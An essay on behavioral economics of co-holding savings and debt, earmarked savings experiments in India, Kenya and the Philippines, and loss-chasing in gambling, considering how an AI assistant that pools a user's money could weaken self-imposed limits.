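The self-control explanation is that the debt is useful because it uses up the card's credit limit, leaving less to spend. Bertaut and Haliassos (2001), in *Debt Revolvers for Self Control*, divide the household into an accountant, who pays the bills and manages the savings, and a shopper, who makes the purchases. These may be two spouses or two sides of one person. Bertaut, Haliassos and Reiter (2009), in *Credit Card Debt Puzzles and Debt Revolvers for Self Control*, develop the idea as a game in which the shopper is more impatient than the accountant.

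Suppose the card in the example has a $4,000 limit. With $3,000 owed, the shopper can charge only another $1,000. If the accountant uses the savings to repay the debt, the shopper can charge the full $4,000 and may soon run up the debt again, with the savings gone. The accountant therefore leaves the debt alone and accepts the $540 cost to limit the shopper's spending. Bertaut and colleagues find that even a modest difference in impatience between the two can produce this result.

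Gathergood and Weber found that co-holders had above-average income and education and were typically more financially literate, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why they hold both savings and card debt. In most of the estimates, co-holders were also more likely to be impulsive spenders. We would expect this combination from people who know their weakness and are guarding against it. But impulsive people are also more likely to run up card debt, so the correlation doesn't prove that co-holders keep the debt on purpose.

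The Australian records provide better evidence. Co-holders there were more likely than other customers to have set their own credit limits below the bank's maximum, using a feature the bank marketed as a tool for self-control. This is also a problem for the theory, because someone who can lower her limit for free doesn't need to pay $540 a year to use it up. She might still prefer the debt if she expected to raise the limit again in a weak moment, or if she wanted the credit for emergencies.

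The theory also requires the savings to be harder to reach than the card. But in Iceland, people can spend from either their savings or their overdrawn account with a debit card and move money between them at any time, so keeping an overdraft doesn't reduce what they can spend. If people co-held to hide money from a spouse, couples should co-hold much more than single people, but Gathergood and Olafsson found only a small difference. Filling up a card with debt may restrain some Americans' spending, but it can't be why these Icelanders co-hold.

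### Separate accounts for separate purposes

Gathergood and Olafsson think mental accounting explains at least part of the Icelanders' co-holding, or keeping savings while in debt. They compared how often people paid for each kind of purchase from an overdrawn account. Gambling was 18 percent above the average for all categories and alcohol 9 percent above, while home renovation was 4 percent below and holidays 6 percent below. People were also about 13 percent more likely to start co-holding on a day when they made a new gambling payment. People seem to keep planned spending in one account and impulsive spending in another, even when this costs them interest.

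The pattern is suggestive but weak. The chance of starting to co-hold on any given day is only about 1.1 percent, so a 13 percent increase brings it to about 1.2 percent. Petrol and medicines, which few people buy on impulse, were also more likely than average to go on the overdraft. Gathergood and Olafsson say they have not established a causal link.

A Mexican experiment provides stronger evidence that people treat savings and debt separately. Medina and Pagel (2023), in *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?*, studied a bank that texted about 2.7 million customers over seven weeks, encouraging them to save, and sent no such messages to another 375,000. The cardholders who a machine-learning method predicted would respond most cut their spending by 7.8 percent and increased their checking balances by 5.1 percent, but the interest they paid on their cards hardly changed.

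The theories predict different results. If people keep a fixed amount of cash for purchases or emergencies and the messages make them more patient, they should use what they save to repay their cards, which charged 35.2 percent interest on average. If the messages make them want to hold more cash, they should borrow more. If they keep savings and debt in separate mental accounts, savings should rise while debt stays the same. More patience combined with a greater desire for cash could also leave debt unchanged, but only if the two effects cancelled almost exactly.

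The most effective message was about "locking away" savings, which suggests that people wanted to protect the money from themselves. But the result is also compatible with people saving for one purpose and borrowing for another without trying to restrain their spending. The distinction matters for an assistant that pools a user's money. If she only wants to keep track of what her money is for, the assistant could use her savings to repay her debt and still show how much she had put aside for each purpose. That could not satisfy her if she kept the savings and debt separate to limit her own spending.

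### If she borrows again

Suppose the assistant repays the $3,000, and the woman then borrows again for things her planner values at 60 cents on the dollar, such as a $100 evening out that is worth $60 to the planner. The planner loses 40 cents on each dollar of this new borrowing, so $1,350 of it cancels the $540 gain.

That figure excludes interest on the new debt. If she borrows at the start of the year at 22 percent interest, each dollar borrowed costs the planner 62 cents, and borrowing $871 cancels the gain. The table gives the same calculation for other kinds of spending, counting only borrowing she would not have done if the assistant had left the debt alone.

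| Planner's value of $1 of new spending | New borrowing that cancels the $540 gain, before interest | With a full year's interest |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | $2,700 | $1,286 |
| 60 cents | $1,350 | $871 |
| 40 cents | $900 | $659 |
| Nothing | $540 | $443 |

In the worst case, she immediately runs the card back up to $3,000. After a year she has the same debt and no savings, and at 60 cents on the dollar her planner is $1,320 worse off. For the median Icelandic co-holder, who could save about $12 a year, a single $30 purchase of this kind would cancel the benefit.

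Whether the assistant should repay the debt depends on how much people borrow when repayment frees their credit. The nearest evidence comes from people whose lenders raised their limits. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Gross and Souleles found each extra $1,000 of available credit added about $130 to a person's debt. If the woman in the example responded the same way to $3,000 of freed credit, she would borrow another $390. Even if that spending were worthless to her planner and she paid a full year's interest on it, she would lose about $476, less than the $540 that repayment saves her. The assistant is therefore right to repay the debt if her response is average.

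It would be wrong only for someone who borrows much more of the freed credit than the average of 13 percent. If her planner values the new spending at 60 cents on the dollar, she would have to borrow 45 percent of that credit to cancel the gain, or 29 percent with a full year's interest.

Some people probably do borrow again after paying off their cards. Gross and Souleles found that when credit limits rose, debt increased most among people near their limits, though it also rose among people well below them. People who deliberately use debt to restrain their spending are likely to borrow more than average once it is paid off. In Bertaut and colleagues' model, households aim to keep their debt at a certain share of their limit, so a woman who aims to owe three quarters of a $4,000 limit would quickly borrow $3,000 again.

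A higher credit limit also differs from a repaid debt. The people in Gross and Souleles's study kept their savings when their limits rose, whereas the woman in the example has just lost hers, which might make her more careful. Gelman and Roussanov's study, which Batista cites, has the same limitation. They found that people who received a new credit card spent more in total, without spending less on their existing cards.

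### If the limit falls when the debt is repaid

A lower credit limit would stop her from borrowing the $3,000 again. If the lender cuts the limit from $4,000 to $1,000 when the assistant repays the debt, the shopper can still spend only $1,000, and the planner keeps the full $540. Under the self-control explanation, this is much better than keeping the debt.

But she now has no savings and only $1,000 of credit. If her car needs a $2,500 repair, she is $1,500 short, whereas before she could have paid from her savings. If being short would cost her $2,700 in lost wages and expensive emergency loans, a 20 percent chance of that happening during the year would cancel the $540 gain.

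Some people may co-hold, or keep savings while owing card debt, because they fear that their lender might cut their credit limit as they repay. People in a model by Druedahl and Jørgensen are reluctant to repay for this reason. Gorbachev and Luengo-Prado found in US survey data that co-holders viewed their future access to credit differently from people who had savings and no card debt. Gathergood and Olafsson, who describe both studies, saw no sign that Icelandic banks cut limits in this way, so the fear can't explain co-holding there.

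The table compares the choices, assuming that the shopper can use the card but not the savings, and that the household can use both in an emergency.

| Arrangement | Saved per year | Credit the shopper can use | Money available in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both savings and debt | $0 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Repay $3,000, limit stays at $4,000 | $540 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Repay $3,000, limit falls to $1,000 | $540 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
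| Repay $2,000, limit falls to $2,000 | $360 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Offset the savings against the debt | $540 | $1,000 | $4,000 |

The last row describes an offset account, which some Australian banks provide with mortgages. The borrower keeps her savings, but the bank subtracts them from her debt when it calculates the interest. Batista suggests that banks could do something similar for credit cards, perhaps at a reduced rate of interest. The table assumes a full offset, so the woman earns no interest on her savings and pays none on her debt. She gets the financial benefit of pooling, while her nearly full card still restrains her spending and her savings remain available for emergencies.

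An assistant can't create such an account by itself, and the lender would have to give up the interest. Batista estimates that co-holders at the Australian bank could together save well over A$35 million a year, mostly at the bank's expense, so banks have little reason to offer one. An assistant can, however, suggest repaying part of the debt and asking the lender to lower the limit by the same amount. In the example, that saves $360 a year and gives the shopper no more to spend. But it halves the money available in an emergency, so the woman should decide whether the trade is worth it.

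## Savings set aside for a named purpose: field experiments

Earmarking means assigning money to a named purpose, with or without a physical or legal lock. A woman might keep $1,000 in an account labelled "car repairs". The label reminds her what the money is for, and because the account is separate, she has to decide to use it. If the bank takes two days to release the money, an impulse may pass before it arrives, and a fee for early withdrawal would give her another reason to leave it alone. An assistant could keep the label on her screen but remove all the other obstacles by making transfers instant. Whether that would harm her depends on which feature was protecting the money. Field experiments can help identify that feature because they give different savers different combinations of them.

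### Wages in sealed envelopes

In *Earmarking and Partitioning*, Soman and Cheema (2011) worked with 146 labourers on a construction project in rural India. The men earned 670 rupees (about $15.50) a week in cash, had never used a bank, and had saved an average of 0.75 percent of their income over the previous six months. A financial planner gave each household a savings target of 40 or 80 rupees a week. Every Saturday, a social worker sealed that amount in plain envelopes or in envelopes printed with photographs of the family's children. Half the households received the money in one envelope and half in two, split equally. Households could open the envelopes whenever they needed the money.

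Over 14 weeks, households with two envelopes saved an average of 414 rupees, compared with 241 for households with one. The effect was largest among those with the higher target.

| Weekly target | Saved with one envelope | Saved with two envelopes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 rupees | 269 rupees | 373 rupees |
| 80 rupees | 211 rupees | 456 rupees |

Households with the 80-rupee target opened at least one envelope in about 85 percent of weeks, whether they had one or two. Once an envelope was open, people found it easy to keep spending from it. A household with all 80 rupees in one envelope could therefore spend the full amount, while a household with two often left the second sealed.

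The photographs, which made the label more vivid, raised savings from 377 to 450 rupees among households with two envelopes. Among households with one envelope, savings rose only from 230 to 251 rupees, a difference that was not statistically significant. Soman and Cheema suspect that the photographs worked by making people feel guilty, but they acknowledge that the pictures may just have reminded people of their goal.

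The results are probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest. Soman and Cheema assigned households to treatments by neighbourhood and social circle, so that families with different envelopes wouldn't discuss them. But they analysed the households as if they had assigned each one separately, so an outbreak of illness in one neighbourhood could look like an effect of the envelopes. Every household received envelopes, advice and weekly visits, so the study can't show how much the envelopes added to the advice.

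A later experiment by Soman and Zhao included households without envelopes. The World Bank's Development Impact blog reports that the control group saved 3.5 percent of its income over six months, while households with a single savings goal and an envelope saved about three times as much.

### A box with a key and a box without one

In *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, Dupas and Robinson (2013) compared a box that savers could open with one that they couldn't. They worked with 113 savings clubs in western Kenya, whose members pay into a common fund and take turns receiving it, and surveyed 771 members. They randomly assigned each club to receive one of four savings devices or none. Everyone heard about health products such as mosquito nets and water filters, and was encouraged to set a savings goal.

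The table gives the results after a year. The figures for the devices are differences from the group that had only a goal.

| Device | Who controls the money | Spending on preventive health products | Could not afford treatment in the past three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The saver | 258 shillings | 31 percent |
| Safe box | The saver, who keeps the key | +169 | −8 points (not significant) |
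| Lockbox | A programme officer, who keeps the key until the saver reaches her goal | +58 (not significant) | −3 points (not significant) |
| Health pot | The club, whose members take turns receiving a health product | +331 | −1 point (not significant) |
| Health savings account | The club treasurer, who releases money for health costs | +18 (not significant) | −12 points |

The safe box raised preventive spending by 66 percent, even though its owner could open it at any time. The lockbox was the same box, but its owner had no key, and it had no clear effect on preventive spending. Dupas and Robinson attribute the difference to the risk of illness. People could spend lockbox money on a mosquito net but not on a clinic visit, so they had reason to be wary of locking it away. The health savings account avoided this problem because the treasurer would release money for treatment.

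This is stronger evidence that an unlocked box helps than that a lock does harm. The difference of 112 shillings between the two boxes was not statistically significant. Lockbox owners were significantly less likely than safe box owners to reach their goals, by 17 percentage points, but members chose their goals after learning which device they would get. A year may also have been too short to judge the lockbox, because some owners were probably still saving for their purchase. Only 31 percent had asked the officer to open the box by then, and those who were using it had an average of 573 shillings inside, compared with 311 in the safe boxes.

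People also seemed content with whichever arrangement they had been given. When the researchers offered lockbox owners their keys after six months, 75 percent refused, and only 4 percent of safe box owners had asked someone else to hold their keys. An assistant that made every savings account accessible by default might therefore draw few complaints, even from people who would have kept a lock if they had started with one.

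### What a label can do without a lock

Dupas and Robinson attribute the safe box's success mainly to labelling. Savers came to think of the money inside as health money, which made them less willing to spend it or give it away. But members without a device had also been encouraged to set a health goal, so a goal alone was not enough, and the safe box added a place to put the money.

Nearly three years after the experiment began, the researchers asked box owners why the box had helped. A third said it gave them a way to save small change, and 32 percent said the money was not immediately on hand. Another 19 percent said it reduced their spending on luxuries, such as ready-made food from the market. Only 6 percent mentioned theft. The box therefore did more than label the money, because a woman who left it at home couldn't spend its contents at the market.

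The box also helped people to refuse requests. Safe box owners rated whether they must give something to anyone who asks, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). They averaged 2.7 when they had cash on hand and 4.3 when the money was in the box. When the researchers asked why the box made it easier to refuse, 51 percent said that the money was for a specific goal, and 24 percent said that other people didn't know about it. Dupas and Robinson did not collect the spending records that could have confirmed these explanations.

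### Who benefits from a lock

The effects differed greatly between savers, which the averages don't show. Dupas and Robinson identified two groups in advance, each about 16 percent of the sample. The first group, "providers", had recently given money to friends or relatives without receiving any. The second, "present-biased" savers, gave survey answers that were more impatient about the present than about the future. The table shows how much each device raised preventive spending, in shillings.

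| Device | Neither group | Providers | Present-biased savers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe box | +223 | +219 | +14 |
| Lockbox | +30 | +283 | +50 |
| Health pot | +239 | +719 | +377 |

The lockbox seems to have helped providers. A lock keeps a saver from using her money freely, but that matters less to her if relatives would have taken the money anyway. The lock also gives her a stronger excuse for refusing them, since she really can't open the box.

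More surprisingly, the lockbox did little for present-biased savers, the people commitment devices might seem designed to help. This is perhaps because a lock prevents withdrawals but doesn't make anyone pay money in. A present-biased woman can accept a lockbox and then keep putting off her first deposit. The health pot required a contribution at each club meeting, in front of people who would notice if someone didn't pay.

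These estimates are rough because each group contained only about 120 people, divided among four devices and a comparison group. Even the increase of 377 shillings for present-biased savers with a health pot was not statistically significant. But the explanation fits what happened when a Philippine bank offered its customers a locked account.

### A locked account in the Philippines

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed an account called SEED with a rural bank on the island of Mindanao (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006). Customers chose a date or a target amount and couldn't withdraw their money until they reached it, except after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the only financial difference was the restriction on withdrawals.

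The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, marketers visited people at home or at work, encouraged them to set a savings goal and offered them the account. A second group received the same visit without the offer, and a third received no visit. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one than other women, which suggests that some of them were aware of their bias.

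After a year, average balances had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the group with no visit. This difference was about 81 percent of what customers had held at the start, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level. Balances rose by 288 pesos more in the offer group than in the group that had only the visit, but this difference was not significant. The share of people who increased their savings by at least a fifth is less sensitive to a few large savers, and it was significantly higher in the offer group than in the visit-only group, by 6.4 percentage points.

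The account therefore probably had some effect beyond that of a written goal. But nobody in the experiment received a separate, labelled account without a lock, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the lock.

After a year, half the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Customers could have had the bank transfer money in automatically, but only 2 of the 202 chose this. Many said they didn't use their ordinary accounts regularly enough for it to make sense. Automatic transfers would suit a person whose wages arrive in her bank account, and an AI assistant could schedule them for each payday.

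Some customers clearly liked the restriction, or at least didn't mind it. Customers left the money in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year. Some of these accounts had as much as 10,000 pesos, enough for a time deposit paying 4.5 to 4.8 percent. An assistant that looked only at returns would have moved that money to earn the customer another 50 to 80 pesos a year, or less than $2. Inertia may explain why customers didn't move it themselves, but the interest they gave up was small in exchange for a restraint that works.

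The lock may also have protected savings from a spouse. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that the offer led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend 1,457 pesos more on durable goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. An assistant that pooled the household's money could defeat the account's purpose for these women, even if they had no trouble controlling their own spending.

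### Whether the effects last

The average effect of SEED seems to have faded. Dupas and Robinson report that the increase in savings fell from 81 percent after a year to 33 percent after two and a half years, when it was no longer statistically significant.

After 33 months, 39 percent of people in the two box groups still had money in their boxes, and 53 percent of those offered a health savings account were still using it. By then the lockbox owners had received their keys, so their boxes worked the same way as the safe boxes. The follow-up did not test whether people were still spending more on health.

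The boxes also had the unexpected effect of causing more savings clubs to close. After 33 months, 6 percent of clubs in the comparison group had closed, and the rate was 23 to 30 percentage points higher among clubs whose members had received boxes. Members who could save at home apparently had less need of a club. Most of them may have been better off, but a present-biased member might have relied on the club to make her pay in. A convenient savings tool could harm people like her, even if they never used it, by drawing other members out of the club.

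### Penalties for breaking a plan

None of these experiments fined people for withdrawing money. A fine helps only if it deters people, and those who withdraw anyway lose money. If the woman with $1,000 for car repairs has to pay a 10 percent fee to use it when she falls ill, she loses $100 even though she had a good reason to break her plan. Galperti cites theoretical work by Amador, Werning and Angeletos showing that a person who is uncertain only about how much she will need to spend now and how much later generally does better with a savings floor alone than with fines as well.

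A fine for missing deposits addresses the problem that the lockbox left unsolved, but it can fail to keep people to their savings plans. In *When Commitment Fails*, John studied a Philippine account that required customers to make fixed, regular deposits. Fifty-five percent of them defaulted on their plans and lost money in penalties. A customer who is only partly aware of her present bias may agree to a penalty that is too small to keep her to the plan, then pay it when she fails. An assistant that helped people set up such contracts could leave them worse off than if they had made no commitment.

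### Borrowing to protect earmarked savings

A label can also keep people from spending savings when they should. Sussman and O'Brien (2016), in *Knowing When to Spend*, studied how people would pay for an emergency when they had savings set aside for something else. According to Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Raid Your Savings Account*, participants could withdraw savings that earned 1 percent interest or borrow on a credit card at 12 percent. They were reluctant to use the savings, especially if the money was meant for a responsible purpose such as college or retirement, and most reluctant if it was set aside for children, even when the children wouldn't need it for many years.

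Suppose a woman charges a $1,000 emergency to her card and repays it after a year. She pays $120 in interest while her savings earn $10, so protecting the savings costs her $110. She might still be right to borrow, because the card company will make her repay the debt, but nobody will make her refill her savings. If she used her savings and then, instead of replacing the $1,000, spent it on things worth 60 cents on the dollar to her planner, the planner would lose $400. Borrowing would therefore be worthwhile if the chance of her doing this were more than 27.5 percent.

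But that reasoning would apply equally to every kind of savings, and the participants' reluctance depended on what the money was for, so guilt is a more likely explanation. Chicago Policy Review's *Spend or Save?* suggests guaranteeing that earmarked savings are automatically replenished after an emergency. An assistant could do this by taking $1,000 from the savings and scheduling repayments from each pay cheque. The woman would avoid the card interest without having to rely on her own resolve to refill the account.

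### If the label stays and the transfer becomes instant

Soman and Cheema imagined a digital version of their envelopes, in which bank customers would divide an account into folders and add photographs. A customer who has to open each folder separately faces a second decision, as the labourers did, but if the assistant draws on every folder to cover a payment, she is in much the same position as a household with one envelope. One advantage of software over paper envelopes is that it can transfer exactly $30 for a $30 bill and leave the rest where it was.

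The safe box is the best reason to think instant transfers may be harmless, because its owners already had the key. But they had to go home to use it, whereas people carry their phones to the market. An assistant could preserve some of that distance by leaving the earmarked money out of the balance it shows at the checkout and never suggesting that money as a way to pay. The woman could still transfer the money instantly, but only if she thought of it herself.

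This kind of distance wouldn't be enough for a person whose relatives know she can send them money in seconds. The Kenyan providers appear to have gained from a box they couldn't open, and the married women in the Philippines from an account with a binding restriction. For people like these, the assistant would need to keep the delay or let someone else control the release, with an exception for emergencies like the one in the Kenyan health account. A present-biased saver may benefit more from a transfer into the account on payday, before she can spend the money.

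## A fixed stake for gambling and a plan to stop after losses

A man who enjoys roulette takes $100 in cash to the casino and leaves his bank card at home so that he will stop playing when the cash runs out. But he still has his phone, which has an AI assistant that can pay from any of his accounts. When the cash is gone, he asks the assistant whether he can afford another $100. It estimates that he will have about $1 million to spend over the rest of his life, and tells him that $100 is 0.01 percent of that.

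The remark is true, but it undoes his rule. Losing $100 uses up his whole stake, which gives him a clear reason to go home. If he compares his losses with $1 million instead, no loss he is likely to make that night will look large enough to stop him. The remark would be just as true of the next $100 and the one after that. If he keeps gambling because of it and loses an extra $100 a week for 30 years, he will have lost an extra $156,000. Like the advice to buy one $30 bottle of wine, the remark counts all his money but only one of his expenses.

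### Samuelson's bet and a bet on red

The case for pooling bets is strong when the odds are good. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

Suppose that the colleague gives a dollar lost 2.5 times as much weight as a dollar won, a tendency that economists call loss aversion. One play is then worth

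½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25,

so he turns it down. If he judges two plays together, he has one chance in four of winning $400, one in two of winning $100 and one in four of losing $200. The pair is worth

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25,

so he accepts. Judging them together helps because a win on one play can cancel a loss on the other. Over a hundred plays, his chance of finishing behind is only about 1 in 2,300.

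Someone who refuses such bets one at a time gives up an average of $50 each time. Economists call this combination of loss aversion and narrow bracketing myopic loss aversion, and have used it to explain why people buy expensive collision insurance for rental cars and why shares have to pay so much more than bonds. Many experiments support the idea, but *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk Taking* reports some recent evidence that it applies only in highly artificial settings.

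The argument for pooling depends on favourable odds, which casinos don't offer. On an American roulette wheel, a bet on red wins 18 times in 38 and pays even money. The table compares it with Samuelson's bet.

| | Samuelson's bet | $100 on red |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of one bet | +$50 | −$5.26 |
| Value of one bet, with losses weighted 2.5 | −25 | −84 |
| Value of two bets judged together | +25 | −94 |
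| Chance of being behind after 1 bet | 50% | 53% |
| Chance of being behind after 101 bets | 0.03% | 70% |
| Chance of being behind after 1,001 bets | Almost zero | 95% |

Two bets on red look less bad when judged together than when judged separately, at −84 each for a total of −168. But combining any number of these bets doesn't make them financially worthwhile. An assistant that considered all the man's future bets alongside all his wealth would count each $100 bet on red as an expected loss of $5.26. He might enjoy the game enough to pay that, but the assistant has no financial reason to encourage him.

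### How earlier wins and losses affect the next bet

Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, found that having just won or lost $30 mattered a good deal to how people judged a bet. It would hardly matter if they considered only the bet's effect on their total wealth. Thaler's 1999 review gives the results of three of their problems.

| What has just happened | The choice | Share who chose the gamble |
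|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | No further gain or loss, or an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 70% |
| Lost $30 | No further gain or loss, or an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 40% |
| Lost $30 | A sure $10, or a one-in-three chance of $30 | 60% |

Thaler and Johnson call the first result the house money effect. People who are ahead seem to treat their winnings as the casino's money, which they don't mind losing. People who had just lost $30 were more cautious about the $9 bet, which was too small to win back their loss. But most of them took the gamble that could bring them back to even.

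Later research casts some doubt on the first effect. In the experiments in *Windfall Gains and House Money*, people consistently took more risk with money they had received without effort, such as a fee for turning up. Earlier gambling wins had this effect much less often.

The wish to break even might explain why people bet more on long shots in the last race of the day. A man who is $90 down with $10 left can't recover his losses with a winning bet at even money, but he can with one at 9 to 1. However, *Are Longshots Only for Losers?* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2016) points out that this explanation assumes that losing bettors drive the increase. People who are ahead might also like to finish with a long shot.

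Access to more money gives the roulette player another way to get even. Suppose he has lost his $100 and the assistant pays for another $100 bet on red. If that loses, he bets $200, and if that loses too, he bets $400. Each bet equals his total losses so far, so a win on any of the three brings him back to where he started the evening.

 Whichever bet wins, he ends the evening exactly even.

He has about an 85 percent chance of recovering this way, and about a 15 percent chance of losing all three bets and going home $800 down. On average, the three bets cost him another $16.63. On most nights the assistant's help would seem to have worked, but without it he could not have lost more than $100.

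### Traders who moved their limits

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) compared people's plans for taking risk with what they then did. People planned to stop after losses and continue after gains, but they tended to chase their losses and stop early when they were ahead.

The 2023 working paper gives figures for 187,521 customers of an online broker between 2013 and 2015. They mostly speculated on exchange rates with borrowed money, and half of their positions lasted less than about four hours. Whenever a customer opened a position, the broker made her set a loss and a gain at which the position would close automatically. She could change these limits later or close the position herself, so the records show both her original plan and whether she followed it.

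Forty-six percent of traders usually planned to accept a smaller loss than gain, 32 percent usually planned the opposite, and 22 percent usually set equal limits, which was the broker's default. Traders most often moved the loss limit further away when a position was losing money, and most often closed a profitable position before it reached the gain limit.

Adjusted for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points wider than its loss limit. By the time traders closed their positions, the median loss limit was 5.5 points wider than the gain limit. Traders closed fewer than 40 percent of positions at a loss, but those losses were much larger than the gains.

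These records can't fully explain the reversal. Some traders may not have thought hard about their limits because they knew they could change them, and some may have been too optimistic about their chances. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which everybody knew the odds.

### The same reversal with 50-cent bets

In the main experiment, 295 people recruited online could bet 50 cents on an even chance of doubling or losing it. One group could make a single bet. A second group received $13 and could make up to 26 bets, deciding after each one whether to continue. A third group had the same money and bets, but first set loss and gain limits that would end the betting automatically.

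Of the 94 people in the third group who chose to bet, 84 percent set a tighter limit on losses than on gains. The average limits were $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains. But people in the second group, who had no binding limits, were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. Since chance alone decided the first bet, the difference is good evidence that the loss itself made people keep going.

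Heimer and colleagues simulated the results of the third group's plans and compared them with the second group's actual results.

| | Results of the plans | Results of actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Finished ahead | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Finished behind | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Where the extreme results lay | Large gains | Large losses |

People who bet without binding limits were therefore more likely to finish ahead. A gambler who remembers how often he has won could conclude that chasing his losses works, and so could an assistant that counted his winning evenings. But chasing occasionally leads to a large loss. The bets in the experiment were fair, so chasing didn't change people's average winnings. In a casino, it also means making more bets at bad odds.

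The stakes were small and the researchers supplied the money, which may have made people more willing to bet. When the researchers stopped presenting the money as something people already had, fewer people accepted the first bet, but the differences between the groups stayed about the same.

People were also more willing to start betting when they could commit to a limit. About 95 percent of the group with binding limits made the first bet, 13 percentage points more than the group that decided as it went along. This suggests that some people foresaw that they would abandon their plans. A reliable limit can therefore draw in people who would otherwise have stayed out. In a casino, those people would lose money on average, even if they all kept to their limits.

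### Why a gambler's plan reverses

*A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2012) had predicted this reversal using prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and give unlikely extreme outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. A gambler who plans to stop when he is losing and continue when he is winning turns a series of even bets into something like a lottery ticket, where he will probably lose a little but has a small chance of winning a lot.

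The formula for the weight that a person gives to an extreme outcome with probability P is

w(P) = P^δ / (P^δ + (1 − P)^δ)^(1/δ).

Here δ, unlike the δ used earlier for patience, measures how far the weights depart from the true probabilities. When δ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman, who developed this version of the theory, estimated δ at 0.65 for their median subject.

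Suppose the gambler plans to make up to five $10 bets at even odds. His chance of winning all five is 3.1 percent, but with δ = 0.65 he gives it a weight of 9.3 percent, which makes the plan attractive. If he wins the first four, he is $40 ahead, and the last bet will leave him either $50 or $30 ahead. The formula now gives the $50 a weight of 44 percent and the $30 the remaining 56 percent, so the bet is worth about $38.80 to him and he would rather keep his $40.

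If he instead ignores his plan and loses the first four bets, he is $40 down, and the last bet will leave him $50 or $30 down. The same weights make playing on feel like a loss of $38.80, so he prefers it to stopping at $40 down. Prospect theory also assumes that people dislike risk when they are ahead and seek it when they are behind, which strengthens both tendencies.

In a 2009 draft, Barberis describes three kinds of gambler. The naive gambler expects to keep to his plan, but once in the casino he chases his losses. The sophisticated gambler who can't commit himself knows he would do the same, so he stays at home. The sophisticated gambler who can commit himself takes a little cash, leaves his bank card behind and plays. In Barberis's model, casinos lose money on the third kind and make it back from the naive gamblers.

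The man with $100 is the third kind until he has a pooling assistant on his phone. If he doesn't foresee that it will help him break his rule, he plays like a naive gambler, and if he does, he may have to give up an outing he would have enjoyed.

This problem differs from present bias, which leads people to depart from a plan whether they have won or lost. Heimer and colleagues show that the beta-delta model of present bias can't produce the pattern they found. So a man who saves patiently for retirement may still chase losses at roulette, and an assistant can't rule that out by looking at his savings.

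### Whether chasing losses is a mistake

The planner's view may not be the right one here, because the plan depends on giving too much weight to an unlikely win. Heimer and colleagues therefore tested whether people would still chase losses if they saw the decision differently. After the first bet, they asked 160 people to state the most they would be willing to lose and to gain in total, including what they had already won or lost.

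On average, people set their gain limits at nearly three times their loss limits, and people who had just lost gave answers that did not differ significantly from those of people who had just won. When people in the middle of a session thought about the whole session, they made much the same choices as people who hadn't started. This supports treating the plan as what people want and chasing losses as a departure from it.

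It also suggests that the assistant would do better to ask the man how much he was willing to lose that evening in total, including the $100 already gone. He might well then remember why he had brought only $100. Comparing the loss with his lifetime wealth distracts him from that question.

### Lottery tickets bought one at a time

Narrower bracketing doesn't always reduce gambling. In *Myopic risk-seeking*, Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein (2008) paid 122 people waiting at a Pittsburgh bus station $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then offered them scratch-off lottery tickets at $1 each.

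One group received the $5 a dollar at a time and decided after each dollar whether to buy a ticket. A second received all $5 at once and decided how many tickets to buy, from none to five. A third could buy either five tickets or none. Nobody could scratch a ticket until the end, so early wins or losses couldn't influence later decisions.

People who decided one ticket at a time bought more than twice as many as people in either of the other groups. Only one person in the second group bought more than two tickets, and 87 percent of the third group bought none. After adjusting for age, education, sex, race and how often people usually played, Haisley and colleagues estimated that the second group bought 44 percent as many tickets as the first. People also bought more when they decided one at a time in a second experiment, where they learned whether each ticket had won before deciding on the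 next.

Haisley and colleagues offer two explanations. People tend to treat a single dollar as too small to matter, but they take $5 more seriously. Going from no chance of winning to one chance also excites them much more than going from one chance to five. Seeing the tickets as a group therefore makes the cost feel larger without making the prize seem much more likely.

People who buy state lottery tickets lose about 47 cents of every dollar they spend on them, so someone who spends $5 a week spends $260 a year and loses about $122 of it on average. An assistant would probably help her by showing her the yearly total, which is a form of broad bracketing. If it told her instead that each ticket cost almost nothing compared with her wealth, it would encourage the thinking that led people in the experiment to buy more.

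The man's $100 stake makes him consider a whole evening's bets together, much as a daily target might make a taxi driver consider a whole day's fares. Grouping the bets stops him treating each one as trivial, and because the group covers only one evening, a loss of $100 still matters.

### Limits that are quick to tighten and slow to loosen

Online gambling companies offer a version of the same rule. A deposit limit caps how much a customer can pay into her account over a period, and a loss limit caps how much she can lose. Whether such a limit restrains her depends largely on how easily she can change it.

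Heimer and colleagues tested this with another 149 people, who set limits on their losses and gains before learning whether the limits would be binding. Of those who reached a limit they could override, 80.7 percent kept betting. Yet people were just as willing to start betting when they could override their limits as when they couldn't. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". A weak limit may therefore be worse than none, since people can decide to gamble because they have set one and then keep betting after they reach it.

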